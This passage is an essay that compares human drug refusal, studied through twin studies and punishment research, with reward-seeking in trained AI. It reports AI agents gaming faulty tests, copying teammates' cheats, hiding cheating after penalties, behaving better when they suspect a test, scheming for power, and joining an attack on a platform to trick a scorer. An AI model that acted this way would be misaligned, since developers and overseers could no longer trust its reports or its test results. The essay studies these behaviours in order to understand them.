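Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. In the simplest version of the method, the correlation between identical twins' answers equals *G* + *S*, where *G* is the share of the variation due to genes and *S* is the share due to the twins' common upbringing. For fraternal twins, the correlation equals *G*/2 + *S*. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives *G*, and the rest of the variation, after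 *G* and *S*, comes from experiences that only one twin had.

Karinen and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for 53% of the variation in condemnation of drugs. According to *Sex, Drugs, and Genes*, a release about the study from the Association for Psychological Science, the rest came from individual experience, and shared upbringing had no appreciable effect. These estimates would imply correlations of about 0.53 for identical twins and 0.27 for fraternal twins.

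The study also tested the idea that people condemn drugs to protect committed relationships. Genes accounted for about 75% of the overlap between condemning drugs and disapproving of casual sex, and individual experience accounted for the rest. The link therefore seems unlikely to come from strict homes that taught children to reject both.

Finns may still have learned their views from the costs of drugs. A twin study explains differences between its participants, and a cause that affects all of them equally adds nothing to those differences. Nearly every participant grew up under Finnish drug law. If the law had led all of them to condemn drugs twice as strongly, the estimates could be the same.

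Some learning from costs would also count as genetic. Suppose a tendency to worry is partly inherited, and worriers pay more attention when a teacher describes an overdose. After the same lesson, identical twins would then have more similar views than fraternal twins. That extra similarity would be counted as genetic, although none of the twins would have condemned drugs without the lesson. The share attributed to individual experience is just as mixed. It includes differences that arise because only one twin saw a friend become addicted, but also differences that arise because one twin misread the question.

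The shares also vary with circumstances and age. *The familial aggregation and co-aggregation of drug use disorder* describes a study of Finnish twins in which genes accounted for 21% of the variation in drinking among women born between 1901 and 1920, but 51% among those born between 1945 and 1957. The figure for men hardly changed. Women's figure probably rose because alcohol became easier for them to get. When few women could drink freely, an inherited taste for alcohol made little difference to their drinking. Penninkilampi, in *Co-Twin Dependence Modifies Heritability of Abstinence and Alcohol Use*, notes that shared upbringing influences drinking more than genes do in adolescence, and that the reverse is likely in adulthood. Parents' warnings could therefore keep a 15-year-old away from drugs during the riskiest years but have little visible effect in a survey of adults.

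### What produced the norms

The diplomats brought something from home that affected how they parked when parking illegally was free. But a Norwegian diplomat had probably spent decades in a country where drivers pay their fines and corrupt officials lose their jobs. She may have parked legally in New York because of a learned aversion like Carla's, or because of a concern for other people that would have developed without any fines. Fisman and Miguel's corruption index does not separate these two explanations, because weak norms and weak enforcement tend to occur in the same countries.

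Studies of immigrants have the same limitation. Christopoulou and Lillard measured British culture by how many British people smoked, but that number reflected the price of cigarettes in Britain, the health warnings and what other people thought of smoking. Ghanaian women may rarely smoke because of religion, because of stigma, or because of habits formed when few women had money for cigarettes.

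To find out what produced a norm, researchers would need a past cost that changed abruptly for some people but not others. They could compare emigrants who left a country shortly before it introduced a harsh drug law with those who left ten years later, once both groups lived in the same city. If the later group avoided drugs more, and the groups were otherwise alike, living under the law probably produced their norm against drug use.

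Diplomats might also provide such a test. Fisman and Miguel wanted to know whether the 2002 crackdown had a lasting effect on people who got used to obeying the rules, but their data covered only New York. Diplomats can also ignore parking tickets in London, Paris and Seoul. Researchers could compare diplomats who moved to one of these cities after three years of enforcement in New York with colleagues from the same country who left New York before enforcement began. If the first group collected fewer tickets, enforcement would have changed their behavior even after it no longer applied to them.

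## What human drug avoidance can show about trained AI systems

Turner argues that a system trained by reward might decline to take control of its reward, and the argument relies on drug refusals like Anna's. How much these refusals support it depends on why people refuse, which the human evidence mostly hasn't settled.

### How reward could teach someone to refuse it

Turner describes reward as strengthening whatever thoughts led to it, so thoughts about reward grow stronger only in someone who was already having them. Someone who sat down to a pizza thinking about how rewarding it would be would become a little more interested in reward, and Turner accepts that this can lead to wireheading.

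On this account, most learners come to care about things in the world first. The robot that gets a reward for putting trash in the can comes to want the trash in the can. If it later learns that a button produces the reward, it can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often, and that the trash would then pile up. That outcome is bad by the robot's current values, so it doesn't press the button. Turner proposes that people decline to wirehead for the same reason, because they expect that it would lead them to neglect their dogs or whatever else they love.

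Turner argues that training selects for anything that goes along with reward as strongly as it selects for wanting reward. This is his reply to the common objection that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects systems that get a lot of it. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its surroundings, training favours robots that want red objects just as much as it favours robots that want reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim in life.

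Tomasik (2014) had reached a similar conclusion by asking whether an agent judges a choice by its present values or by the values it will have afterwards. An agent that uses its later values can rewrite itself to be delighted with anything, while one that uses its present values would see that rewrite as a disaster. Tomasik gives example weights that a person might put on happiness, including 1 for their own and 0.5 for each child's and a brother's. Suppose a woman with these weights could enter Nozick's experience machine, which would add 4 points to her happiness but take 3 points each from her two children and her brother, who need her. She would refuse because the weighted loss of 4.5 is larger than her gain of 4.

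But she would plug in if somebody else looked after her family just as well. Harm to others is an external cost, so her refusal is cost-based by the definitions used here. The robot's refusal is conditional in the same way. If it could first arrange for another machine to collect the trash forever, its concern about trash would give it no reason to avoid the button.

Turner offers the explanation of why people refuse drugs only as a current best guess. Some people care strongly about reward and many seem to care about it weakly, which Turner considers the strongest remaining evidence that trained agents might value reward for its own sake.

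### Whether risk explains the refusal

Some people travel to other countries because drugs are easier to get there. Some become addicted, and others use small or moderate amounts for years. People who never start have to consider their health, addiction, the police and much uncertainty about the drug's effects on them. A cautious person might decline for those reasons alone, even if they didn't love a dog or anything else that the drug threatened. If such caution explains most refusals, the robot would leave the button alone only when pressing it seemed dangerous.

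Food offers a rough check, because it gives pleasure with few of these costs. It is legal and sociable, and nearly everyone eats some things purely for the taste. Tomasik lists junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control as ways people satisfy their desires without improving their chances of survival. So people often take a reward when it carries little risk.

*Reward is not the optimization target* is consistent with this, since it predicts only that reward will not be the main thing a trained agent cares about. Few people organise their lives around delicious food, but Turner guesses that most, unless they were really hungry, would prefer the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza to a pizza without the pleasure. That fits the survey in which just over half of the participants accepted a pleasure pill. But pleasure may not be the same as reward. *Wireheading*, a reference page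 on the forum LessWrong, mentions evidence that stimulating the brain's reward centre can make people want more stimulation without making them happy.

Overeating makes people ill, and a full stomach ends most meals, so people's moderation with food doesn't show that their values restrain them. Tomasik points out that a learner without boredom or diminishing returns may exploit one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or thirst. Evolution gave people limits like these, but a machine would have them only if its designers or training provided them.

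A failure rate that sounds reassuringly low for teenage drug use could still be worrying in AI, because one powerful system that seized control of its reward might do great harm. Among American 12th graders, 1.4% had recently used cocaine. If each of 100 independently trained AI systems had the same chance of seizing its reward, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. The 1.4% rate is only an illustration, not an estimate of how real AI systems behave.

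### Learning from other people's addictions

Most people know that heroin feels good and could probably find some if they tried. Many would say they avoid it because addiction would ruin their plans. This is Turner's argument in everyday terms, since they are judging the drug by what they want now.

People who refuse heroin to protect their plans have to know what it would do to those plans, and hardly any of them found out by taking it. They have seen or heard about people with addictions, which is also how people learn an aversion secondhand. The refusals that best fit Turner's argument therefore depend on other people having suffered the costs.

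The same dependence appears in Turner's essay in its discussion of young learners. A robot might press the button by chance early in training, and the reward would then make it press again. Turner would therefore keep the button away from the robot until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it. For similar reasons, Turner would keep cocaine out of a crib until the child can understand the consequences of addiction, which are an external cost.

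A machine would have no addicts to learn from unless its designers supplied some. They could train it alongside other agents, let a few of those agents wirehead, and see whether the machine learned from their example. Language models may already have a substitute, because the human writing they learn from includes many accounts of addiction. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) describes these models as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits strongly influence how the system behaves. A character based on human writing might share the human wariness of drugs, but it isn't clear that the wariness would extend to the model's own reward signal, especially since human writing also includes stories about clever machines that will do anything for reward.

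### How far the evidence should change anyone's mind

Suppose someone starts out thinking that the value-based and cost-based explanations of a person's behaviour are equally likely. They expect the person to avoid hard drugs with probability 0.9 if the value-based explanation is right, and 0.8 if the cost-based one is. They then learn that the person does avoid hard drugs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the value-based explanation becomes

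(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

It has barely moved from 0.5, because both explanations predicted the same thing.

A cost-removal test is much more informative. Suppose the person has a 0.8 probability of still abstaining after the costs disappear if the value-based explanation is right, and a 0.2 probability if the cost-based explanation is right. The second number is above 0 because a person may not believe the costs are gone or may never be offered the drug. If the person abstains, the probability of the value-based explanation rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

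Carla complicates this result because she passes the test with a value that came from the cost. The table therefore divides the value-based explanation into values that came from costs and values that came from something else. Its third column gives the probabilities after the cost-removal test. The last column adds a history comparison, which finds that people who never faced the costs also abstain. The table gives this finding a probability of 0.8 if the values came from something else and 0.2 otherwise.

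| Explanation | At the start | After people abstain without the costs | After people who never faced the costs abstain too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from another source | 25% | 40% | 73% |
| Values learned from costs | 25% | 40% | 18% |
| Present costs | 50% | 20% | 9% |

The cost-removal test makes both kinds of value more probable by the same amount, so no amount of such evidence can separate them, but the difference matters for AI. If people refuse drugs because of values they acquired through unrelated rewards, as Turner proposes, a machine trained on ordinary tasks might acquire values that work the same way. If people's values came from arrests and overdoses, their refusals are no reason to expect similar values in a machine that never encountered anything similar. Whether an AI would face costs of its own for tampering with its reward is a separate, open question.

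Only the history comparison in the last column supports values from another source as the explanation, and people who grew up without any drug costs are very hard to find. Even if the result were clear, some of those values could come from evolution.

### What evolution may have supplied

People with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug. They have many other innate drives, such as hunger, curiosity and the desire for friends, and these compete with the drug. When someone is severely depressed, music and company can lose their appeal, so less competes with the drug. A machine whose only source of reward was a button would start in a similar position.

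Addiction also tends to make people less capable, which limits the harm they can do to get the next dose. A machine might instead become more capable as it learned to get more reward.

A stronger objection is that evolution supplied the reluctance. People may care about real outcomes, not just their feelings, because ancestors who cared only about their feelings left fewer descendants. A machine that learned only from its own reward would not have inherited this concern. A simple machine might find videos of the button as rewarding as the button itself. A more intelligent one would try to get someone to press the real button, and an even more intelligent one might notice the wire behind the button and target that instead.

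If a machine is rewarded when someone presses a button, a clever version of it would not necessarily bypass the button and send the reward signal through the wire itself. An agent judges a plan by the values it has before carrying it out. If it wants someone to press the button, bypassing the button would not achieve that, however well the agent understands the wiring. Similarly, nobody becomes addicted to cocaine by learning how it works. A person's current values may stop protecting them after a first dose, though, because the dose can change the values they use to judge the next one.

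Evolution can also make a particular drug less attractive. Tomasik argues that if a drug were common enough in a species' environment, evolution would favour individuals that didn't find it very rewarding. The gene variant behind the alcohol flush shows that inherited differences can protect people from a drug, whatever made the variant common. But purified cocaine and heroin date only from the nineteenth century, so evolution has had little time to produce a specific defence against them.

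*Shard theory*, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, holds that people start with a few crude innate rewards and build their values from them during their lives. These values are many separate influences on behaviour, which different situations activate. In *The heritability of human values*, Miller (2022) used twin studies to argue that the theory overstates the role of learning. Miller cited an analysis of 17,804 human traits in which genes accounted for 49% of the variation on average and family upbringing typically for very little. Moral, political and religious values are also partly heritable.

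A reader of Miller's essay objected that heritability can't support the conclusion. The Finnish twin study, for example, explained only differences between people who grew up in the same country. Genes might determine how rewarding a child finds sugar, company or danger, while the child still learns every adult value from experience. Shard theory is therefore compatible with a heritability of about one half.

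If the values that people learn through reward protect them from drugs, Turner's account has to explain why some people become addicted to fentanyl and others don't. Merely having such a value isn't always enough, since many people with addictions love their dogs.

### Values that seek and values that forbid

Caring about a dog gives a person something to pursue, while a learned aversion only gives them something to avoid, and this may affect how the two develop. Someone who likes juice seeks it out and drinks it, which strengthens the habits that led to it, including planning ahead. Someone who has learned not to eat mouldy food just leaves it alone, so the habit gets little further practice. Reinforcement learning needs choices that affect the reward. Once a person reliably avoids mould, their outcomes barely vary from day to day, so there is little left to learn.

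An AI that had learned from penalties not to kill people might be in the same position. Its other aims would keep developing and might eventually lead it to favour plans that caused deaths, but not obviously enough to trigger the prohibition. An AI that wanted to protect people would have a reason to look for such plans and prevent them.

The distinction isn't absolute. Avoiding mouldy food can take planning, such as throwing out old food and shopping in time. A man who always carried a juice dispenser would have little more to learn about getting juice. Prohibitions can also last a long time. For example, Carla's aversion would last if it faded only through contact with the drug.

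A prohibition may persist without spreading to new situations. Anna's aversion to cocaine might not stop her from taking an unfamiliar pill unless someone called it a drug, but her wish to keep a clear head would apply to the pill too. Similarly, an AI with an aversion to one button might not avoid a new way of getting the same reward.

### Several motives for the same behaviour

AI developers have the same difficulty identifying their systems' motives that an observer has identifying Anna's. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask which motives training is likely to produce. They treat an AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen that pattern. In their example, a coding system earns reward by passing tests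 and getting a good score from another model.

They describe three kinds of motive that could all do as well as possible in this training.

| Motive | Why the system does well in training | What it might do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or something closely tied to it | It wants the reward | Continue to do whatever seems likely to earn reward |
| A long-term goal that calls for scheming | Good results lead developers to deploy it, which gives it more power | Try to take power from people |
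| A patchwork of narrower motives | Each motive suits some of the training tasks | Anything from much the same as before to seeking power |

Developers don't specifically want any of these. They might want a system that follows instructions, but such a system can earn less reward than the other three if a faulty test rewards the wrong answer. Which motive develops also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, such as the tendencies a system brings from its earlier training on text. They loosely compare their model to Bayesian inference. As with drug avoidance, when every explanation predicts the same evidence, the result depends on the priors.

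One test they describe resembles the party where cocaine has no costs. In an "honest test", developers credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A system that wants reward accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to remove this tendency. A system that wants to keep its influence refuses so as not to reveal its motives. But a system with the values its developers intended would presumably refuse too, so a refusal is as hard to interpret as Anna's.

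An AI could also acquire something like a learned aversion. If developers caught and penalised a shortcut a few times early in training, the system might never try it again, even though a subtler version would earn more reward. Carla avoids a harmless drug for much the same reason. Mallen and Shlegeris find it somewhat plausible that early lessons shape AI motives in this way, and accept that their model would then be little help in predicting them.

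An AI system might also come to value a means as an end, as Allport's young mother did. If a scheming system did nothing in training except pursue reward, it could lose its original goal through disuse and end up wanting reward for its own sake. Turner hopes training will avoid that motive.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (Mallen, 2026) argues that motives matter because systems that behave identically in training may behave very differently once people rely on them. Mallen compares this to humans. Curiosity, the pursuit of status and the desire for children all helped some of our ancestors, but they now lead people to very different lives. Mallen also thinks the earlier model left out an AI's own reflection, which may be the main influence on its motives, and that culture explains much of what humans want. Reflection and culture both matter for Anna, who has thought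 about the kind of person she wants to be and learned most of what she believes about cocaine from other people.

### Turner's later defence

By 2025, language models often cheated on programming tasks, for instance by writing in a test's expected answers instead of solving the problem. People asked Turner whether this *reward hacking* meant that AI systems wanted reward after all. Turner (2025) replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that the term covers both finding an unintended way to pass a test and trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by rewriting the code that calculates it. Turner's 2022 argument was about the second kind of behaviour, and Turner thought almost everything researchers had observed by 2025 was the first.

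The two are not always easy to tell apart. One reader of Turner's post described a system that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead overwrote the timer so that it showed zero seconds. It is debatable whether the timer was part of the reward or only something the reward measured. Another reader thought that recent models wanted to "solve the task" in a sense that included tampering with tests. That reader agreed that the models were not pure reward-seekers, but expected training to push capable systems some way toward reward-seeking.

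Turner also withdrew one of the original arguments, which weakens the comparison with people. Children come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Turner had expected thoughts about reward to come similarly late in AI systems, too late to become their main motive. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so such thoughts may occur from the start, and training could strengthen them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

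The reasoning a model writes before it acts doesn't establish its motives either. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may want reward for its own sake, want it as a means to something else, or just be using the word "reward" loosely. Researchers had the same trouble interpreting students' statements that they didn't want to get high.

### What the human case can support

In people and animals, a learned aversion can outlast the bad consequences that produced it, as it did in Solomon's dogs. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether an AI system would keep avoiding something after its developers stopped penalising it. People also show that a brain can learn partly from reward without making reward its main aim, although evolution, affection and fear may all have contributed to that.

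None of this shows how often learned aversions last. Nobody knows what proportion of the people who avoid cocaine would still avoid it if it had never had any costs, or how many of the rest would keep their aversion once the costs were gone. Even if researchers knew both numbers for people, the numbers could be very different for an AI system with different drives and a different history. To find out how long a penalty would keep influencing a system, an engineer would have to apply the penalty, remove it, and see what the system did.

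## Experiments that ask the same question of AI models

Suppose a company asks an AI model to write a program and supplies automatic tests to check it, one of which expects the wrong answer. The model could pass every test by making the program give the wrong answer in that case, which would be reward hacking. Instead, it writes a correct program and reports the faulty test. Its honesty is as hard to interpret as Anna's refusal. The model may have learned something like an objection to cheating, or it may expect a penalty and would cheat if it thought the trick would work. It may also have missed the trick, like someone who has never used cocaine because nobody has offered them any.

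Researchers can control a model's past, which they could never do with Anna's. They can make identical copies of a model, penalise cheating while training half of them, and then test every copy with and without the prospect of a penalty. This fills all four cells of the two-by-two design, including the one for those who have never faced a cost, which is nearly impossible to fill with people. But even the copies in that cell have learned about costs indirectly, because language models first learn from human writing, which contains many accounts of cheating that ends badly for the cheat.

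A present cost also means something slightly different for a model. The numbers that determine its behaviour, called *weights*, normally stay fixed after training, so a penalty can no longer change them. The model can only respond to what its input text implies about the consequences. Researchers can therefore vary the present cost by changing that text, and vary the model's past by changing its training.

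### When cheating appears to pay

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that changed the text given to AI models but not the models' weights. The experiments used programming problems with one faulty test and a total of 20,111 AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task. Vaid instructed each agent not to rig its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task honestly. Some agents worked alone, while others could open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted, usually with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it.

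The table shows how often agents cheated in several of the experiments. All of them ran on the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task, and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate | 68% |
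| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Most of the agents were honest when they worked alone, but the same model, under the same rule, cheated nearly every time after a cheat appeared to have paid off. Someone who had seen only the top row might conclude that the model objects to cheating, but whatever kept those agents honest was too weak to prevent cheating once there was evidence that it worked.

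In the audit experiment, news that somebody in their position had been punished for cheating reduced the share of agents who cheated from 96% to 68%. The majority who still cheated may have judged that a second audit was unlikely.

The teammates' file also showed agents how to cheat, so expected consequences can't explain the whole difference. When Vaid gave lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Some agents in the top row may therefore have been honest only because they had no working cheat.

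Vaid's preferred explanation is that the agents treat acceptance as permission. Vaid measured a small open model's internal activity on a scale where 0 was working alone and 1 was being told that cheating on the tests was allowed. The activity scored 0.49 when the model saw a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label, though the margins of error overlap. If Vaid is right, the label changed what the agents took the rule to be as well as what they expected to happen to them, much as students may take legalisation as a sign that marijuana is fine.

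A teammate's disapproval greatly reduced cheating, but only if it came early enough. When the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents copied it if nobody warned the team, 12 did after one honest agent warned the team, and 2 did after two warnings. Once the cheat had passed the check, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The effect on later behaviour was short-lived. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 7 percentage points (39% compared with 32%). This is more like the rats that avoided the lever only in the chamber where they had received shocks than like a change in values.

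Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled "accepted". Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid planted the first cheater in each network and decided who could see whom, which avoids much of Manski's reflection problem.

The same problem arises outside the laboratory. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that the reason the agents most often gave in their written reasoning was to learn how their test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. The agents encouraged one another on a message board, but the Cooperative AI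 Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may therefore have been easy to persuade, like teenagers who choose friends with similar tastes.

One model in Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, behaved quite differently. It saw a teammate's cheat accepted in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Like the Norwegian diplomats in New York, it faced the same situation as the others but had a different past. The two companies' training differs in too many ways to say what caused this behavior, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than an OpenAI model did. Researchers have to change parts of a model's history one at a time to find out which ones matter.

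### The same answers in a different context

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) changed a single feature of the training and made a model cheat more by training it only on honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with one incorrect test. In an extra instruction, they told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the incorrect ones, and that it would not be rewarded otherwise. With this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time.

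The researchers generated ten answers to each problem, discarded those that cheated, and checked the rest by hand. They then trained the model on the remaining 146 honest answers in two ways. In standard training, they kept the instruction that had encouraged cheating in front of each answer. In what they called *re-contextualised* training, they deleted that instruction, so the same answers appeared to be responses to an ordinary request.

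After standard training, the model cheated less on new problems of the same kind. After re-contextualised training, it cheated significantly more than before, even though it had never practised cheating.

The difference probably arose because the answers included the model's reasoning. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. The instruction had provided an obvious reason for this attention to the tests, so deleting it taught the model to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to. It is as if Anna practised turning down cocaine by dwelling each time on how good it would feel.

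The forbidden-toy experiments had a similar structure. Children who all left the toy alone formed different attitudes depending on how much outside reason they had to do so. The mechanism is probably different, since a child may draw conclusions about himself, whereas training only makes a given text more likely in a given context. In both cases, behaviour at the time did not reliably show what the child or model had learned.

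Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the answers from GPT-4o-mini. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often before the training. In those two models, the answers' honest endings apparently had more effect than their suspicious reasoning. In every model, re-contextualised training still led to more cheating than standard training.

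Turner thinks the result supports the view that reward strengthens the thoughts that lead to it. One reader of the post objected that this goes beyond the evidence. The researchers trained the model to reproduce written reasoning, so it unsurprisingly reasoned that way more often. That doesn't show that training strengthens whichever internal process produced an answer, because a different process might produce the same words more easily. Training on the answers without the reasoning would show how much the reasoning mattered, and Azarbal agreed that this would be worth doing. The finding also comes from one coding task and a close variant of it, and the researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

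The same technique should also work in reverse. In a later method, which Azarbal calls recontextualisation, a model first answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour. The researchers then pair those answers with more permissive instructions and reinforce the model for giving them. They want the model to behave well even when its instructions permit misbehaviour, much as parents who set rules hope their child will still behave well after leaving home.

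Vaid cites several studies, including Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), in which reward hacking spread from the tasks where models had learned it to unrelated tasks. People likewise extend an aversion from one drug to everything called a drug.

### Whether varied training makes models think about reward

A model might come to seek reward because its training covers many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this possibility with equations, not trained models. On each attempt at a task, the imagined model either reasons about how its work will be graded and acts on that, or relies on a skill specific to the task. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, the model gets better at whichever approach it uses more, and some of what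 it learns carries over to similar tasks.

When a model is trained on only one task, reasoning about the grader can displace task-specific skills if it gets more reward from the start, or if it starts level and improves faster. Adding more varied tasks favors it further, provided it has some advantage on average and transfers to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. For example, working out what the grader rewards may help with both sorting a list and writing a poem, while knowing how to sort a list is little help with writing a poem.

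The rarer such reasoning is at first, the more tasks it needs to prevail. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number of tasks needed by about the same factor. If that factor were 3, a model that initially thought about the grader in 1 of every 10,000 attempts would need nine times as many tasks as one that did so in 1 of every 100.

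If this explanation is right, good behaviour could have different causes after narrow and broad training. A model trained on a few tasks may be honest because it has never reasoned about the grader, while one trained on thousands may be honest because it has inferred that graders reward honesty.

The model's author accepts that some of its assumptions may be unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task by one route doesn't help with the other. One reader thought the model should account for the extra learning needed to reason about reward, since a network that has to learn each task's skills anyway may gain nothing from that step. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over from task to task, though it has nothing to do with reward. The author proposes checking the equations by measuring both routes in small language models.

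Chance may matter as well as variety. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the strategies that a learner happens to try early get more practice and can displace the others. Two copies trained with the same rewards might therefore develop different motives, so researchers who compare training histories need to train several copies on each history.

### Penalties that stop

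The closest match to Carla's case would be a model that learned under a penalty and then carried on without it. *NormGym* (2026) has the beginnings of such an experiment. It trained small agents, built on two standard kinds of neural network (MLP and CNN), to reach goals in a simulated space while following a norm that they had to work out for themselves. The agents gained 10 points for progress towards the goal, and in one version they also lost 20 points for breaking the norm and 5 for a collision.

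| Agent | Penalties in training | Completed the task | Completed it and kept to the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| MLP | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| CNN | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| CNN | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The penalties severely reduced the agents' performance and hardly improved their conduct. Rats in the punishment experiments also froze at the sight of both levers at first, but they then learned which one brought shocks. The agents mostly stayed at that first stage. An agent that has mostly stopped pursuing its task would look well behaved to someone who counted only broken rules. *NormGym* removed both penalties together, so the norm penalty may not have caused the drop in performance. Each agent also trained either with penalties or without them throughout, so the experiment shows what agents learn from penalties but not how long the effect lasts after the penalties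 stop.

Penalties can also teach models to conceal cheating. Vaid cites studies in which models that had lost reward for detectable cheating kept cheating but learned to hide it, and in which the hiding spread to new tasks. A model that never appears to cheat may therefore be cheating undetected, rather than holding back because of its values or the penalty.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) makes a more general argument against penalties. It claims that reward can only teach a model to weigh the penalty for breaking a norm against the gain, so the model will break the norm whenever the gain is larger. It concludes that for the most important norms, developers should remove the forbidden actions from the model's options.

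People can also treat a penalty as a price. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes a well-known study in which nurseries began fining parents who picked up their children late. More parents then came late, because they saw the fine as the price of permission.

Carla's aversion of 3.57 can be outweighed. It stops her from taking a drug that gives a pleasure worth 3 but wouldn't stop her if the pleasure were worth 4. It would still count as a value in a cost-removal test. Researchers who wanted to know whether a model had learned this kind of aversion or a firmer rule would have to remove the penalty and also raise the temptation, to see whether the model eventually gave in. Few human values would withstand every temptation, so giving in wouldn't prove that the model had only been avoiding punishment.

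Two further designs test how long the effects of training last. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) first teaches models to misbehave, for example by using hints in multiple-choice questions instead of working out the answers. It then trains the habit away and trains the models further to see whether it returns. Like the rats that took cocaine before anyone punished them for it, these models had the habit first, so the experiment can show only whether an existing habit stays suppressed.

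*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment that would be closer to Anna's case. An open language model would first train in an environment that teaches it a rule, and then in a "sandbox" where training tends to make it break the rule. A second version of the model would train in the same environments in the opposite order. The researchers would record how long each model took to first break the rule, how many exposures it took to reverse its tendency, and whether it followed the rule in unfamiliar situations.

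The time to the first violation matters because a learner that never breaks a rule can't discover that the penalty has gone, as with the dogs that kept jumping. Models are more likely than people to find out, because a model may attempt millions of tasks in training, while Anna gets few chances to try cocaine. A model with a random 1 in 1,000 chance of cheating on each attempt has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 1,000 attempts and is almost certain to do so in 10,000. Each unpunished success then makes the next one more likely, so a learned aversion that could protect a person for life might disappear from a model within a week of further training.

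*Alignment by Socialization* also considers a KL penalty, which reduces a model's reward as its behaviour drifts from that of an earlier version. The researchers expect a stronger penalty to make the rule last longer. But the penalty would itself be a present cost of changing, so a rule that lasted only because of it would still depend on a cost.

### Models that suspect a test

People often don't believe researchers who tell them that an act is harmless. Models can similarly recognise a test, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Even if a model identifies a situation as a likely test, it won't necessarily behave differently.

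Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that a suspicion of being tested had influenced a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

In a small experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, from 34% to 7%. It made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate was 57% without the line and 53% with it.

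With the line, Fable 5.2 was honest in 93% of runs, but at least 27 of those 93 points depended on the line. The model may have expected a bad result to have consequences, or it may have taken the line as a hint that the task was about honesty. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one rather artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws that nobody had planted as a trap, although it almost never cheated on most of the tasks that were traps.

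This makes a cost-removal test difficult to run, because the test works only if the model believes that the penalty is gone. The model may keep expecting the penalty unless researchers say they have removed it, but someone setting a trap would say the same thing. The "honest test" that Mallen and Shlegeris describe has the same weakness, since the model's answer is informative only if the model finds the developers' offer credible.

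The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule can show how much evidence is lost. The table uses the same even odds and the same probabilities of abstaining without the costs, 0.8 and 0.2, but assumes that a model also behaves well whenever it suspects a test, whatever its motives. The rates of suspicion are illustrative.

| Runs in which the model suspects a test | Probability of the value-based explanation if it behaves well | Probability of the cost-based explanation if it cheats |
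|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 52% | 80% |

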